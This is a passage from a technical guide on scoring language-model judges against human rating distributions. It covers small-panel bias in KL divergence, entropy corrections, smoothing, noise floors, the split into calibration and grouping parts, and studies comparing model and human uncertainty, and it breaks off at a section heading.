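Comparing scores between columns can mislead because the number of raters affects the bias. The near judge scores 0.206 with three raters per reply, slightly worse than the constant judge's 0.202 with ten, although its true KL divergence is 91% lower. Percentage improvements are also unreliable, since with five raters the near judge's KL divergence appears to be only 51% lower. Two datasets with equal numbers of raters can also have different biases if people use more of the scale in one than in the other.

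Other measures that use observed shares have similar problems. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimated how many independent human raters would show as much variety in their errors as a panel of 32 language models. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, the estimate was 4.24 people when all 100 labels per item defined the human distribution, 3.70 with ten labels and 3.35 with five, although the models' answers were the same each time. Error in the human reference shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction, so the models look more alike than they are.

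### Entropy corrections

The bias comes from the entropy of the observed shares, so a better entropy estimate should reduce it. The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1) / (2m) to the observed entropy, where K is the number of different ratings people would use for the item and m is the number of ratings collected. This lowers the estimated KL divergence by the same amount. Evaluators rarely know K, so *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) counts only the different ratings that appear in the sample.

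Counting only the ratings that appeared can make the correction too small when it is most needed. If five raters all choose 4, only one rating has appeared, so the correction is zero, even if a fifth of the population would have chosen something else. The correction can also be too large if we count every point on the scale. For the reply above, a five-point scale would give a correction of 0.4, and the perfect judge would get a KL divergence of about −0.20.

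The jackknife, which Arora and colleagues also describe, recomputes the entropy with each rater left out in turn and uses the change to estimate the bias:

jackknife entropy = m × H(all raters) − (m − 1) × average H(one rater left out)

For the same reply, these methods leave the following errors in the perfect judge's expected KL divergence.

| Correction | 3 raters | 5 raters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.288 | 0.198 |
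| Miller–Madow, ratings that appear | 0.201 | 0.120 |
| Miller–Madow, three ratings known to be in use | −0.045 | −0.002 |
| Jackknife | 0.102 | 0.053 |

The jackknife can give strange values for single items. For a panel that splits four to one, it estimates an entropy of 0.703, which is above the maximum possible for a yes/no question. This matters little when the evaluator averages over hundreds of items, because averaging reduces random errors but not bias.

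No correction works reliably with three to five raters. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) gives an error bound for Miller–Madow that requires at least 15 observations per category, or 75 raters on a five-point scale. The correction may still help with fewer raters, but the bound no longer applies. In simulations by Arora and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate was never the best, but the best alternative depended on the distribution and the sample size.

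The choice of estimator can determine a study's conclusion. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) estimated how much a classifier could still improve on GoEmotions, a dataset with about 3.4 raters per text. With seven emotion categories, the observed rating shares implied that even a perfect classifier would disagree with a random rater 25.8% of the time. A Bayesian estimator designed for small samples put that figure at 39.1% from the same ratings. The classifier's error rate was 38.8%, so it could improve by 13 points according to the first estimate and not at all according to the second.

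A paper can sometimes show that the Miller–Madow correction doesn't affect its findings. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) estimated entropy from five sampled answers at each step of a model's reasoning and looked for steps where it rose. The smallest rise was 0.12 nats. One extra distinct answer changes the correction by 0.1 nats, so the correction could not have reversed any finding.

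### One rating per item

With one rating per item, the observed entropy of each item is always zero, and no correction can recover the human entropy. For example, suppose 1,000 replies have one yes/no rating each, and 600 of the ratings are yes. It could be that 60% of people would say yes to each reply, or that everyone would say yes to the same 600 replies and no to the other 400. The ratings are consistent with both cases. A judge that gives 0.6 to every reply has a cross-entropy of 0.673 in either case, but its KL divergence is 0 in the first and 0.673 in the second. Software that computes KL divergence from these ratings will return the cross-entropy, because the observed entropy is zero.

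We can still compare two judges, because the difference between their cross-entropies equals the difference between their KL divergences. Maia Polo and colleagues rely on this. Their abstract reports better agreement in KL divergence, while their experiments measure cross-entropy against human labels, which on Chatbot Arena means one user's choice per pair. A lower cross-entropy after correction supports their claim of improvement, but it doesn't measure how far the corrected judge remains from the human distribution.

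One rating per item can be enough to compare judges precisely. With 1,000 replies from the running example and one rating each, the near judge's expected advantage over the constant judge is 0.133 nats, with a standard error of 0.013. The expected gap between the near and matching judges is only 0.013 nats, but that is still more than twice its standard error of 0.005. These standard errors are calculated from the difference in the two judges' losses on each reply. Treating the near and matching judges' average losses as independent would raise the standard error from 0.005 to 0.020, because it would ignore that both judges do badly on the same surprising ratings. For the near and constant judges, the standard error would rise only from 0.013 to 0.014.

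### Zeros and very small probabilities in the judge's distribution

The judge's probabilities can distort KL divergence as well, and here the distortion differs between judges. Suppose one rater in five chooses a rating to which the judge gave a probability of 0.000001. That rating contributes

0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.000001) = 2.44 nats

If the evaluator raises every probability below 0.01 to 0.01, the contribution falls to 0.60. When this happens on one item in twenty, the choice of floor changes the judge's average by about 0.09 nats, seven times the near judge's true KL divergence.

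Sometimes the judge's probability for an unlikely rating isn't known. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) read only the five most probable tokens because OpenAI's interface limits how many it returns. They consider the rest negligible, often below 0.000001. Ignoring those tokens is reasonable for accuracy, but a missing rating could add nothing or several nats to KL divergence, depending on whether a rater chose it and what number replaces the missing value. The fifth token's probability gives an upper limit for any omitted token.

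Zeros also arise when a rare rating doesn't turn up in the sampled runs. Maia Polo and colleagues sample their reasoning judges 50 times, so adding 0.01 to every probability is like adding half a vote to each rating. With ten runs, half a vote would be 0.05, so still adding only 0.01 would give an unseen rating a much lower probability without more evidence against it. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* warns that badly chosen added counts can make entropy estimates worse than leaving the data alone.

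Sampling a judge's answers worsens its expected score even when none of the estimated probabilities is zero. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) covers the case where both distributions are estimated from samples, and separates the bias into an entropy part and a part from the smoothed second distribution. On item C, where 60% of people say yes, the matching judge has a KL divergence of 0 if its probabilities are known exactly. If they are estimated from ten runs, with half a vote added to each answer, its expected KL divergence is 0.048. The near judge, with exact token probabilities, scores 0.029. Sampling one judge and reading the other's token probabilities can therefore reverse their order, however many people rate the items.

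Smoothing alone can also improve a judge's score. The table shows how adding a constant to both probabilities and rescaling them affects the scores of two judges in the running example.

| Constant added | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident judge | 0.631 | 0.609 | 0.470 | 0.242 | 0.142 |
| Constant judge | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.146 |

Smoothing the overconfident judge's probabilities with a constant of 0.01 removes a quarter of its KL divergence, and a constant of 0.1 brings its KL divergence below the constant judge's. Smoothing in effect corrects overconfidence, so an evaluator who smooths one judge's probabilities but not another's would credit the first judge with an improvement that came from the smoothing.

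Papers should report the constant, whether they add it or use it as a minimum, and how often human raters chose a rating whose probability the constant changed. They should also repeat the comparison with one constant several times smaller and one several times larger. If the ranking of the judges changes, KL divergence mostly reflects how improbable ratings are treated. In that case, squared error is a useful second check because it has an upper limit.

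### Finding the noise floor

In the first table of this section, the matching judge's row is the noise floor. Real data doesn't come with a matching judge, but a large group of raters can approximate one. On a dataset like ChaosNLI, with 100 labels per item, an evaluator who wants the floor for panels of five can draw five raters as the reference and use the shares among the other 95 as the prediction. The average KL divergence over repeated draws is slightly above the floor (by about 0.005 nats on a yes/no question) because the 95 ratings are also noisy. The reference group must be the same size as the panels that score the judge.

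When there are few raters, noise in the predicting group makes the estimated floor too high. If ten people rate each reply in the running example, the evaluator can split them into two groups of five and add half a vote to each answer in the predicting group. The estimate is then about 0.19, but the true floor is 0.116. With so few raters, simulating panels from the judge's own probabilities works better, as with calibration error. For the near judge and five raters, the simulated floor is 0.118 and the expected score is 0.129. The difference of 0.011 is close to the judge's true KL divergence of 0.013.

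The two groups must not share raters, because comparing a person with a panel that includes them rewards the person for agreeing with themselves. A model has a similar advantage if it is trained on the ratings later used to score it. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* avoids this by training on 80 of ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item and testing on the other 20. Inoshita also splits the raters, and treats a classifier that beats the estimated human limit as a sign of an error, such as leaked labels or a badly estimated limit. A judge whose KL divergence is clearly below the noise floor should be checked for the same kinds of error.

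Squared error makes it easier to compare a judge with people. The shares from m raters have an expected squared error of J / m, where J is the average over items of 1 − Σₖ πₖ². Li, Yu and Li divide J by a panel's squared error to find how many human ratings per item would estimate the human distribution equally well. In the running example J is 0.35, so the near judge is equivalent to 32 raters, the constant judge to 2.7 and the overconfident judge to 2.5. Li, Yu and Li's real panel of 32 models, with one vote per model, was equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 raters on the three ChaosNLI tasks.

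### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval for KL divergence should come from resampling whole items, as for calibration error. Resampling the raters within each item as well adds the small-panel bias a second time. For example, a panel that splits three to two has an entropy of 0.673. Drawing five ratings from it with replacement gives panels with an average entropy of 0.556, so the computed KL divergence rises by another 0.117 on average. The resulting interval can lie entirely above the original estimate.

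Resampling items also assumes that ratings of different items are independent. If the same five people rate everything, one unusually strict rater affects every item, and the interval describes only how the judge compares with those five. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that reliable comparisons needed more ratings when its simulations tracked raters across items. For mean absolute error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 on one of toxic comments. Storing an anonymous rater identifier with each rating lets an evaluator check for this dependence between items.

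### More items or more raters

Suppose an evaluator can pay for 1,000 ratings. The table shows the bias in the KL divergence estimates for the near and constant judges, and the standard error of the difference between the two estimates.

| Raters per item | Items | Standard error of the difference | Bias in each judge's KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.527 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.016 | 0.116 |
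| 10 | 100 | 0.019 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.048 | 0.005 |

Comparing judges is best done with as many items as possible, while measuring how close one judge is to people requires more raters per item. The advice on comparing judges holds for any two judges with known probabilities. The variance of the average difference between them is (b + w/m) / n, where n is the number of items, m is the number of ratings per item, b is the variance between items, and w is the variance between ratings of the same item. If the total number of ratings, n × m, is fixed, no other value of m gives a lower variance than m = 1.

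New items often cost more than new ratings, because someone has to collect the responses and run the judge on them, perhaps 50 times. If an item costs as much as c ratings, the best number of raters per item is √(c × w / b). In this example w is 0.147 and b is 0.021, so with c = 4 the best number is about five. A pilot study with at least two raters per item can estimate the variances w and b. This method is part of generalizability theory, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* uses to choose the numbers of items and raters for AI benchmarks.

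Published simulations seem to support the opposite advice. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated two systems, one deliberately worse, and searched for the smallest number of ratings that could tell them apart. On three datasets about toxicity, safety and offensiveness, accuracy needed 1,000 to 2,500 ratings and worked best with one or two raters per item, while KL divergence needed 1,000 ratings and worked best with 100 to 300 raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of this research, concludes that evaluators often need more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

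Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the simulated systems answer. They produce sampled ratings instead of probabilities, as Pandita and colleagues acknowledge, so with few ratings per item both distributions are noisy. If a judge's probabilities are known, only the human distribution is noisy. Using so many raters per item also leaves very few items. At 200 raters each, 1,000 ratings cover five items, which is enough in a simulation that draws every item from the same fitted distribution, but a real judge may fail on a kind of reply that those five items don't include.

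One thousand ratings can also be too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that telling apart systems with similar performance can require 25,000 to 50,000 ratings. In its simulations, separating two systems by mean absolute error took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) provides a simulator that estimates p-values from a single test set while allowing for variation in both items and responses. Evaluators can use it to run this kind of calculation for the size of difference they care about.

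Training a judge is a separate problem from scoring one. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, models trained on ten labels per ChaosNLI item achieved 87% to 95% of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 labels gave, but they needed 20 to 50 labels per item to learn which items divide people. *Judging with Confidence* compared judges trained on 50,000 labels, with either ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts or one label for each of 50,000. The single labels gave the better judge. For Gemma-2-9B, without written reasoning in the training data, the mean squared error was 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten per prompt. The two judges were also trained with different methods, so the result can't be attributed to the division of labels alone.

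*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* suggests assigning more raters to items that are likely to divide opinion. This makes sense for KL divergence, because an item on which everyone agrees has no bias to reduce. But the evaluator should predict disagreement from the item itself rather than from the first few ratings. If each item gets three raters, and seven more only when those three disagree, an item that 80% of people accept will have an average observed share of 87%, because only unanimous panels stop at three.

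An evaluator who needs both a ranking of the judges and the level of their KL divergence can combine the two designs. For example, 950 items could get one rating each and another 50, chosen at random, could get 20 each, for 1,950 ratings in total. The evaluator would estimate the judges' cross-entropies from all 1,000 items, then subtract the human entropy estimated from the 50, preferably with the jackknife. In the running example, variation among the 50 items would give the entropy estimate a standard error of about 0.02. That is too large to distinguish the near judge from the matching one by their KL levels, but either is easy to distinguish from the constant judge.

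## What each measure reveals about a judge

Accuracy, calibration error and KL divergence disagree about the judges in the running example. The table brings together their scores from the earlier sections.

| | Accuracy against the true majority | Calibration error against individual labels | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching judge | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident judge | 100% | 0.24 | 0.631 |
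| Constant judge | 75% | 0 | 0.146 |
| Near judge | 75% | 0.0675 | 0.013 |

If we leave out the matching judge, the overconfident judge scores best on accuracy, the constant judge on calibration error, and the near judge on KL divergence.

The overconfident judge has perfect accuracy but the worst KL divergence, because accuracy doesn't depend on the judge's confidence. The constant judge is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between replies. The near judge disagrees with the majority of raters on item C, yet its KL divergence is one eleventh of the constant judge's.

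Collecting more ratings would not settle the disagreement between measures. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that two measures can rank some pair of judges in opposite orders unless one measure is an increasing function of the other on every item. The paper gives agreement with the majority and KL divergence as one example of two measures that can conflict in this way.

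### Splitting KL divergence in two

KL divergence combines two faults, and a short derivation separates them. Take all the items to which a judge gives the same distribution q, and let c be the average human distribution among them. For one of these items, with human distribution π, we can put c in the middle of the formula:

KL(π ‖ q) = Σₖ πₖ ln(cₖ / qₖ) + Σₖ πₖ ln(πₖ / cₖ)

Now average over the group. In the first sum only πₖ varies from item to item, and its average is cₖ, so the sum becomes KL(c ‖ q). The second sum is already KL(π ‖ c). Therefore

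average KL(π ‖ q) = KL(c ‖ q) + average KL(π ‖ c)

The first term, the calibration part, is zero when the judge's distribution equals the average human distribution in the group. The second, the grouping part, is the loss from giving the same distribution to items whose human distributions differ. For the whole dataset, we average each part over the groups, weighting each group by its number of items.

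The overconfident judge gives 0.99 to items A, B and C, where on average 73.3% of people say yes. The calibration part of its KL divergence is 0.656 for each of these items and 0.429 for item D, which averages to 0.599 over the four items. If the judge gave A, B and C 0.733 instead, the KL divergence would still be 0.086 on A, 0.003 on B and 0.042 on C. Item D is alone in its group and adds nothing, so the grouping part, also averaged over the four items, is 0.033.

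| | Calibration part | Grouping part | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching judge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident judge | 0.599 | 0.033 | 0.631 |
| Constant judge | 0 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| Near judge | 0.013 | 0 | 0.013 |

(The overconfident judge's parts add up to 0.631 before rounding.)

The same split works for squared error and every other strictly proper score, meaning one that only the true probabilities can optimize. Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, sufficiency, and the decomposition of proper scores*, proved this for any finite number of possible ratings, extending a 1982 result by DeGroot and Fienberg for yes/no outcomes. His version starts from the score of a forecast that always states the overall shares, as the constant judge does. It subtracts the information in the judge's groups, which forecasters call resolution, and adds the calibration part. For the overconfident judge's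 log loss, that gives

0.673 − 0.113 + 0.599 = 1.159

A judge could gain at most 0.146 nats by telling these items apart, so the overconfident judge's two groups capture 78% of the available information. Its total log loss doesn't show this. Conversely, *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) warns that a complex model can achieve a low loss through high accuracy while remaining badly calibrated.

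### Which part recalibration can remove

Recalibration replaces each distribution a judge gives with another, using only the judge's output, so items that shared a distribution before still share one afterwards. The best replacement is c, which removes the whole calibration part and leaves the grouping part unchanged. The overconfident judge would then give 0.733 to items A, B and C and 0.2 to item D, for a KL divergence of 0.033. To improve further, it would have to give A and C different probabilities, which requires a better model, better instructions or more information about the replies.

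*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) checked this on simulated data with known true probabilities. Recalibration brought the calibration part of the squared error close to zero and left the grouping part almost unchanged. The grouping part was much smaller for a model with two input variables than for a model with one, and rounding a model's scores to a few values increased it.

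Evaluators who save only a judge's printed verdicts are rounding in the same way. The near judge says yes to A and B and no to C and D. The best predictions anyone can make from those verdicts alone are 80% yes for A and B and 40% for C and D, which gives a grouping part of 0.059. The overconfident judge loses no information when reduced to verdicts, so after recalibration its verdicts are more informative than the near judge's.

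A judge can have a grouping part of zero and still rank items badly. The shuffled judge from the KL section, which gives the right four probabilities to the wrong items, is an example. All of its 0.638 nats belong to the calibration part, because a table that turned 0.2 into 0.9, 0.6 into 0.7, 0.7 into 0.6 and 0.9 into 0.2 would correct it completely. Nobody would normally fit such a table. Most recalibration methods keep the order of the judge's probabilities, so the best they could do here is give 0.6 to every item, for a KL divergence of 0.146. Temperature scaling also never moves a yes/no probability across one half, so it can't turn the near judge's 0.48 on item C into 0.6.

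### What one score implies about the others

A judge with zero KL divergence gives the human distribution on every item. It is therefore calibrated against individual labels, and its top rating is always the majority's, barring ties. The overconfident judge has full accuracy and the constant judge has perfect calibration, but neither has zero KL divergence.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) shows that a judge with perfect accuracy and no calibration error can still give the wrong probabilities for individual items. The recalibrated overconfident judge meets both conditions, yet it gives items A and C the same 0.733 probability of a yes, when 90% of people say yes to A and 60% say yes to C.

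On a yes/no question, a judge with full accuracy and perfect calibration can still have a KL divergence of up to 0.22 nats. This happens if it gives yes a probability of 0.8 on every reply in a set where 60% get a unanimous yes and the other 40% split the raters almost evenly, with yes just ahead. A divergence of 0.22 nats is worse than the constant judge's score in the running example.

A small KL divergence guarantees a small calibration error. By Pinsker's inequality, the average gap between the judge's probability of yes and the human share is at most √(KL / 2), and calibration error can't exceed that gap. For the near judge, the limit is 0.08 and the actual calibration error is 0.0675. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee high accuracy, though. If 51% of people say yes on each item and a judge always gives yes a probability of 0.49, its KL divergence is 0.0008 but its accuracy is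 zero.

### Why calibration error and the calibration part can disagree

Calibration error and the calibration part of KL divergence both compare q with c, but they measure the gap differently. Suppose 5% of people object to each reply in one half of a dataset (the mild replies) and 50% object to each in the other half (the divisive replies). The low judge predicts the correct rate for the divisive replies but a rate close to 0% for the mild ones. The high judge is correct on the mild replies but predicts 60% for the divisive ones.

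| | Mild replies (5% object) | Divisive replies (50% object) | Calibration error | Calibration part of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low judge | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
| High judge | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

The low judge has half the calibration error but seven times the calibration part of KL, so the two measures rank the judges differently, and neither is wrong. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) defends the absolute gap because it limits how much miscalibration can distort the expected payoff of a decision. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.05 can shift the expected payoff by at most 0.05. The calibration part of KL is the better choice if it would be a serious failure for a judge to give near-zero probability to something that one person in twenty believes.

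Binning also causes disagreement. Sorting the near judge's probabilities into two bins split at 0.5 lowers its calibration part from 0.013 to 0.005, just as it lowered the calibration error. It also raises the grouping part from 0 to 0.059, because each bin contains items with different human shares. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that binning can only increase the grouping part. Coarse binning therefore makes a judge look better calibrated and less discriminating than it is.

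Confidence calibration error can also be zero for a miscalibrated judge. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) describes a class of "proper" calibration errors that rule this out. The calibration part of KL belongs to this class because it is zero only when q equals c in every group. The choice of calibration error affects how to recalibrate judges as well as how they rank. In *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, Popordanoska, Gruber and Tiulpin (2023) conclude from their experiments that the best recalibration method depends on which calibration error one wants to reduce.

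### Diagnosing a judge from its scores

The pattern of the three scores usually indicates what is wrong with a judge. KL divergence is easier to interpret when compared with the noise floor and with the baseline (0.146 in the running example) of a judge that gives the overall shares to every item.

| Accuracy | Calibration error | KL divergence | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
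| High | High | Above the baseline | Overconfidence | Recalibration |
| High | Near its noise floor | Between floor and baseline | Picks the right side but treats different items alike | A judge that separates items better |
| Any | Near its noise floor | Close to the baseline | Hardly separates items at all | A judge that separates items better |
| Low | Low | Near the floor | Narrow misses on evenly split items | Often nothing |
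| Low | High | Above the baseline | Probabilities that run the wrong way | A check for swapped labels or response order, then a better judge |

Overly cautious judges can also have high calibration error. A judge that gives 0.55 to items A, B and C and 0.45 to item D has full accuracy and a calibration error of 0.20, close to the overconfident judge's 0.24. But its KL divergence is only 0.121, because it never gives a tiny probability to an answer that many people choose. The two faults can be distinguished by comparing average confidence with agreement, since confidence is lower than agreement for a cautious judge and higher for an overconfident one.

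When the pattern is unclear, an evaluator can estimate the two parts of KL directly. The evaluator fits a recalibration on half of the items, then computes the judge's log loss on the other half before and after applying it. The drop in log loss estimates the calibration part and needs only one rating per item. The recalibrated log loss minus human entropy estimates the grouping part, and estimating human entropy needs several ratings on at least some items. For the overconfident judge, log loss would fall from 1.159 to 0.560, and human entropy is 0.527, so the estimates would be 0.599 for the calibration part and 0.033 for the grouping part.

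A poor recalibration makes the calibration part look too small and the grouping part too large. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fitted recalibrations for several credit risk models and tested them on separate data. Recalibration lowered log loss from 0.73 to 0.55 for a logistic regression but raised it from 0.52 to 0.63 for a random forest. That rise gives a negative estimate of the calibration part. The true value can't be negative, so the estimate indicates a badly fitted recalibration.

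Even when every item has only one rating, Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to put a lower bound on the grouping part by dividing the items that share a score into regions of similar items and comparing label frequencies between regions. Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to a set of replies, half long and half short, and people say yes to 80% of the long ones and 60% of the short ones. The judge looks calibrated on the set as a whole, but its grouping part there is at least 0.024 nats. The comparison also shows what the judge has missed, in this case the effect of length. Small regions need the same correction for sampling noise as small bins.

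### A single verdict

Accuracy is the natural measure if the judge's verdict stands in for the majority's. Other decisions can depend on a threshold other than 50%. Suppose a company publishes a reply without review if at least 80% of people would find it helpful. Of the four items, only A qualifies. The table shows how many of the four decisions each judge gets right at the 80% and 50% thresholds.

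| Correct decisions | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Matching judge | 4 | 4 |
| Overconfident judge | 4 | 2 |
| Overconfident judge, recalibrated | 4 | 3 |
| Constant judge | 3 | 3 |
| Near judge | 3 | 4 |

Guerdan and colleagues call this measure decision consistency and recommend choosing judges with the eventual decision in mind. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the two directions of KL divergence selected different judges. Under one assumption about what the raters meant, one judge matched people's decisions on 61% of comments and the other on 6%.

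Counting mistakes weights them all equally, but some are worse than others. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives the best threshold from how harmful each of the two kinds of mistake is. The loss from a wrong decision is proportional to the distance between the true share and that threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the near judge's mistake on item C, where 60% of raters say yes, causes a third as much loss as the constant judge's mistake on item D, where 20% do.

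The analysis also shows when recalibration is worthwhile. Miscalibration does no harm if q and c fall on the same side of the threshold. Grouping does harm only when a group contains items from both sides, and the risk is greatest when c is close to the threshold. At a threshold of 80%, recalibrating the overconfident judge's output to 0.733 correctly holds back B and C, but also holds back A. Moving the threshold instead would not separate A from B and C, because the judge gives all three the same output.

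### Deferring uncertain items to people

A company may want the judge to handle most items and people to handle the rest. Good calibration isn't enough to choose which items go to people, since the constant judge is perfectly calibrated but equally confident about every item. The overconfident judge has the same problem because it is 99% sure every time. The near judge is least certain about item C, the only one it gets wrong, so sending that item to people raises its accuracy on the rest to 100%. A direct test is to remove the items a judge is least sure about and measure how much the error on the others falls.

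What counts as uncertain depends on the purpose of the human ratings. Extra ratings can make up for a judge's uncertainty about how people split, but they can't remove real disagreement. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates these two sources of uncertainty with a regression, fitted to existing ratings, that estimates how far to trust the judge's prediction for each item.

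He first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as the judge, read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would come out. The estimate of the judge's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error, but only 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. The judge's stated confidence did not indicate how accurate it was. That confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the bias, and 15 when the description was so informative that the predictions were almost exact.

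On ChaosNLI, Lail gave each item between zero and ten existing labels and selected a tenth of the items for further labelling. Choosing items by the judge's estimated ignorance reduced error, measured as Manhattan distance, by 15.0, compared with 8.2 for total entropy and 14.3 for choosing the items with the fewest labels. According to the regression, the judge was about equally trustworthy on every item, so nearly all the useful information was in the label counts. Choosing the items with the fewest labels is therefore worth trying before a more elaborate method.

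### Estimating how common a property is

The share of helpful replies can mean the average share of people who call a reply helpful, or the share of replies that most people call helpful. The judges perform very differently on these two measures.

| | Average probability of yes | Share of items with a yes verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 75% |
| Matching judge | 60% | 75% |
| Overconfident judge | 74.5% | 75% |
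| Constant judge | 60% | 100% |
| Near judge | 56% | 50% |

Estimating the average share only requires the judge's probabilities to be right on average, which is a weaker condition than calibration. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) simulates a case where 20% of items have the property of interest. A weak classifier's raw scores averaged 35%, but recalibrating them on a labelled sample gave an estimate of 19.7% (95% interval 18.3% to 21.2%). A strong classifier gave 20.4% with a narrower interval.

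A judge's ability to tell items apart matters when the mix of items changes. Suppose replies like item D grow to 70% of the set and the other three kinds shrink to 10% each. The average share of yes falls to 36%. The near judge's estimate falls to 37%, but the constant judge still reports 60%. Wu and Resnick found the same weakness when they applied their recalibrated classifiers to a new set in which 60% of items had the property. The strong classifier estimated 53% and the weak one estimated 24%.

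To estimate the share of replies that most people find helpful, an evaluator can correct the judge's verdicts for their error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the two rates required, which come from items that both people and the judge have rated. Sensitivity is the share of true yes items that get a yes from the judge, and specificity is the share of true no items that get a no. The standard correction is

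corrected share = (share of yes verdicts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The near judge has a sensitivity of 2/3 and a specificity of 1, so correcting its estimate of 50% gives the right answer, 75%. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for the constant judge, so that judge's estimate can't be corrected. The method also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same on new items, just as using a calibration curve assumes that the curve stays the same.

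### Reproducing the range of opinion

Some uses need the whole distribution for each item, such as showing a writer how readers are likely to split, or simulating a panel of raters. For these, use item-by-item KL divergence, or squared error if near-zero probabilities don't matter much. Suppose we simulate five raters by drawing five answers from a judge's distribution. On item C, five real people would all agree 9% of the time, while five draws from the overconfident judge would agree 95% of the time, and five from the near judge 6%. The constant judge matches the real raters exactly on item C, but its simulated panels would also be unanimous 9% of the time on item A, where real panels are unanimous 59% of the time and the near judge's panels 44%.

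## How language-model judges score before correction

Several studies from 2026 compare the distributions of human raters' answers with those of language models before any retraining or adjustment to match the raters. Most have the models label emotions or pairs of sentences, because datasets for these tasks keep every rater's answer. Only a few have the models grade responses or essays, so some of the findings may not carry over to AI judges.

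### Uncertainty where people disagree

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, collected 640,000 responses from four models to find out whether a model's uncertainty rises where people disagree. Half of the responses concern GoEmotions, a dataset in which three to five people marked the emotions in each online comment, using 28 categories. Each model labelled 2,000 comments, giving ten answers per comment at each of four temperatures. The judge distribution for a comment is the share of each emotion among a model's 40 answers. For comparison, they included a version of RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions labels.

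| | Jensen-Shannon divergence (base 2) | KL divergence | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 19.9 | 0.228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 19.0 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 14.2 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 14.6 | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | not reported | 0.471 |

For each of the four unmodified models, entropy has only a weak positive rank correlation with human entropy, so it is a poor guide to which comments divide people.

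Even this weak correlation may have little to do with uncertainty. The models were instructed to select every emotion that applied, so a model that always answers "anger and disgust" has a distribution spread across two emotions without being uncertain. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was 0.216 at temperature 0, where repeated answers should be nearly identical, and 0.209 at temperature 1. Most of the correlation therefore probably comes from how many emotions the model selects at once.

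The KL column mostly reflects how the calculation handles zero probabilities. An emotion that a model chose even once in 40 answers gets a probability of around 0.01, which limits its contribution to about 5 nats. Averages of 14 to 20 nats are possible only if people often chose emotions that the model never chose. GPT-5.4-mini looks much worse than Llama 3.1 8B by KL divergence but slightly better by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

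GPT-5.4-mini's Jensen-Shannon divergence rose from 0.448 on comments where all raters agreed to 0.654 on comments where no two raters shared a label. The other models followed the same pattern. Small panels explain part of this rise. If six emotions are equally common among a comment's readers and three raters choose three different ones, a judge that gives exactly the right probabilities would still have a divergence of 0.31.

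RoBERTa's better scores show that GoEmotions contains patterns of disagreement that a model can learn. But the 2,000 comments appear to come from the whole dataset, so RoBERTa may have been trained on some of them, which could somewhat inflate its advantage.

The other half of the responses concern EmoBank, where people rated how pleasant, exciting and empowering each sentence felt on scales from 1 to 5. Most sentences had five to seven raters. Here the study compared average ratings. Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error, 0.41 points against 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini, but its ratings followed people's less closely. On pleasantness, its correlation with the human averages was 0.49, while GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.67. Qwen3-8B's ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale, which avoids large errors much as the constant judge does.

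### Overconfidence and an exception

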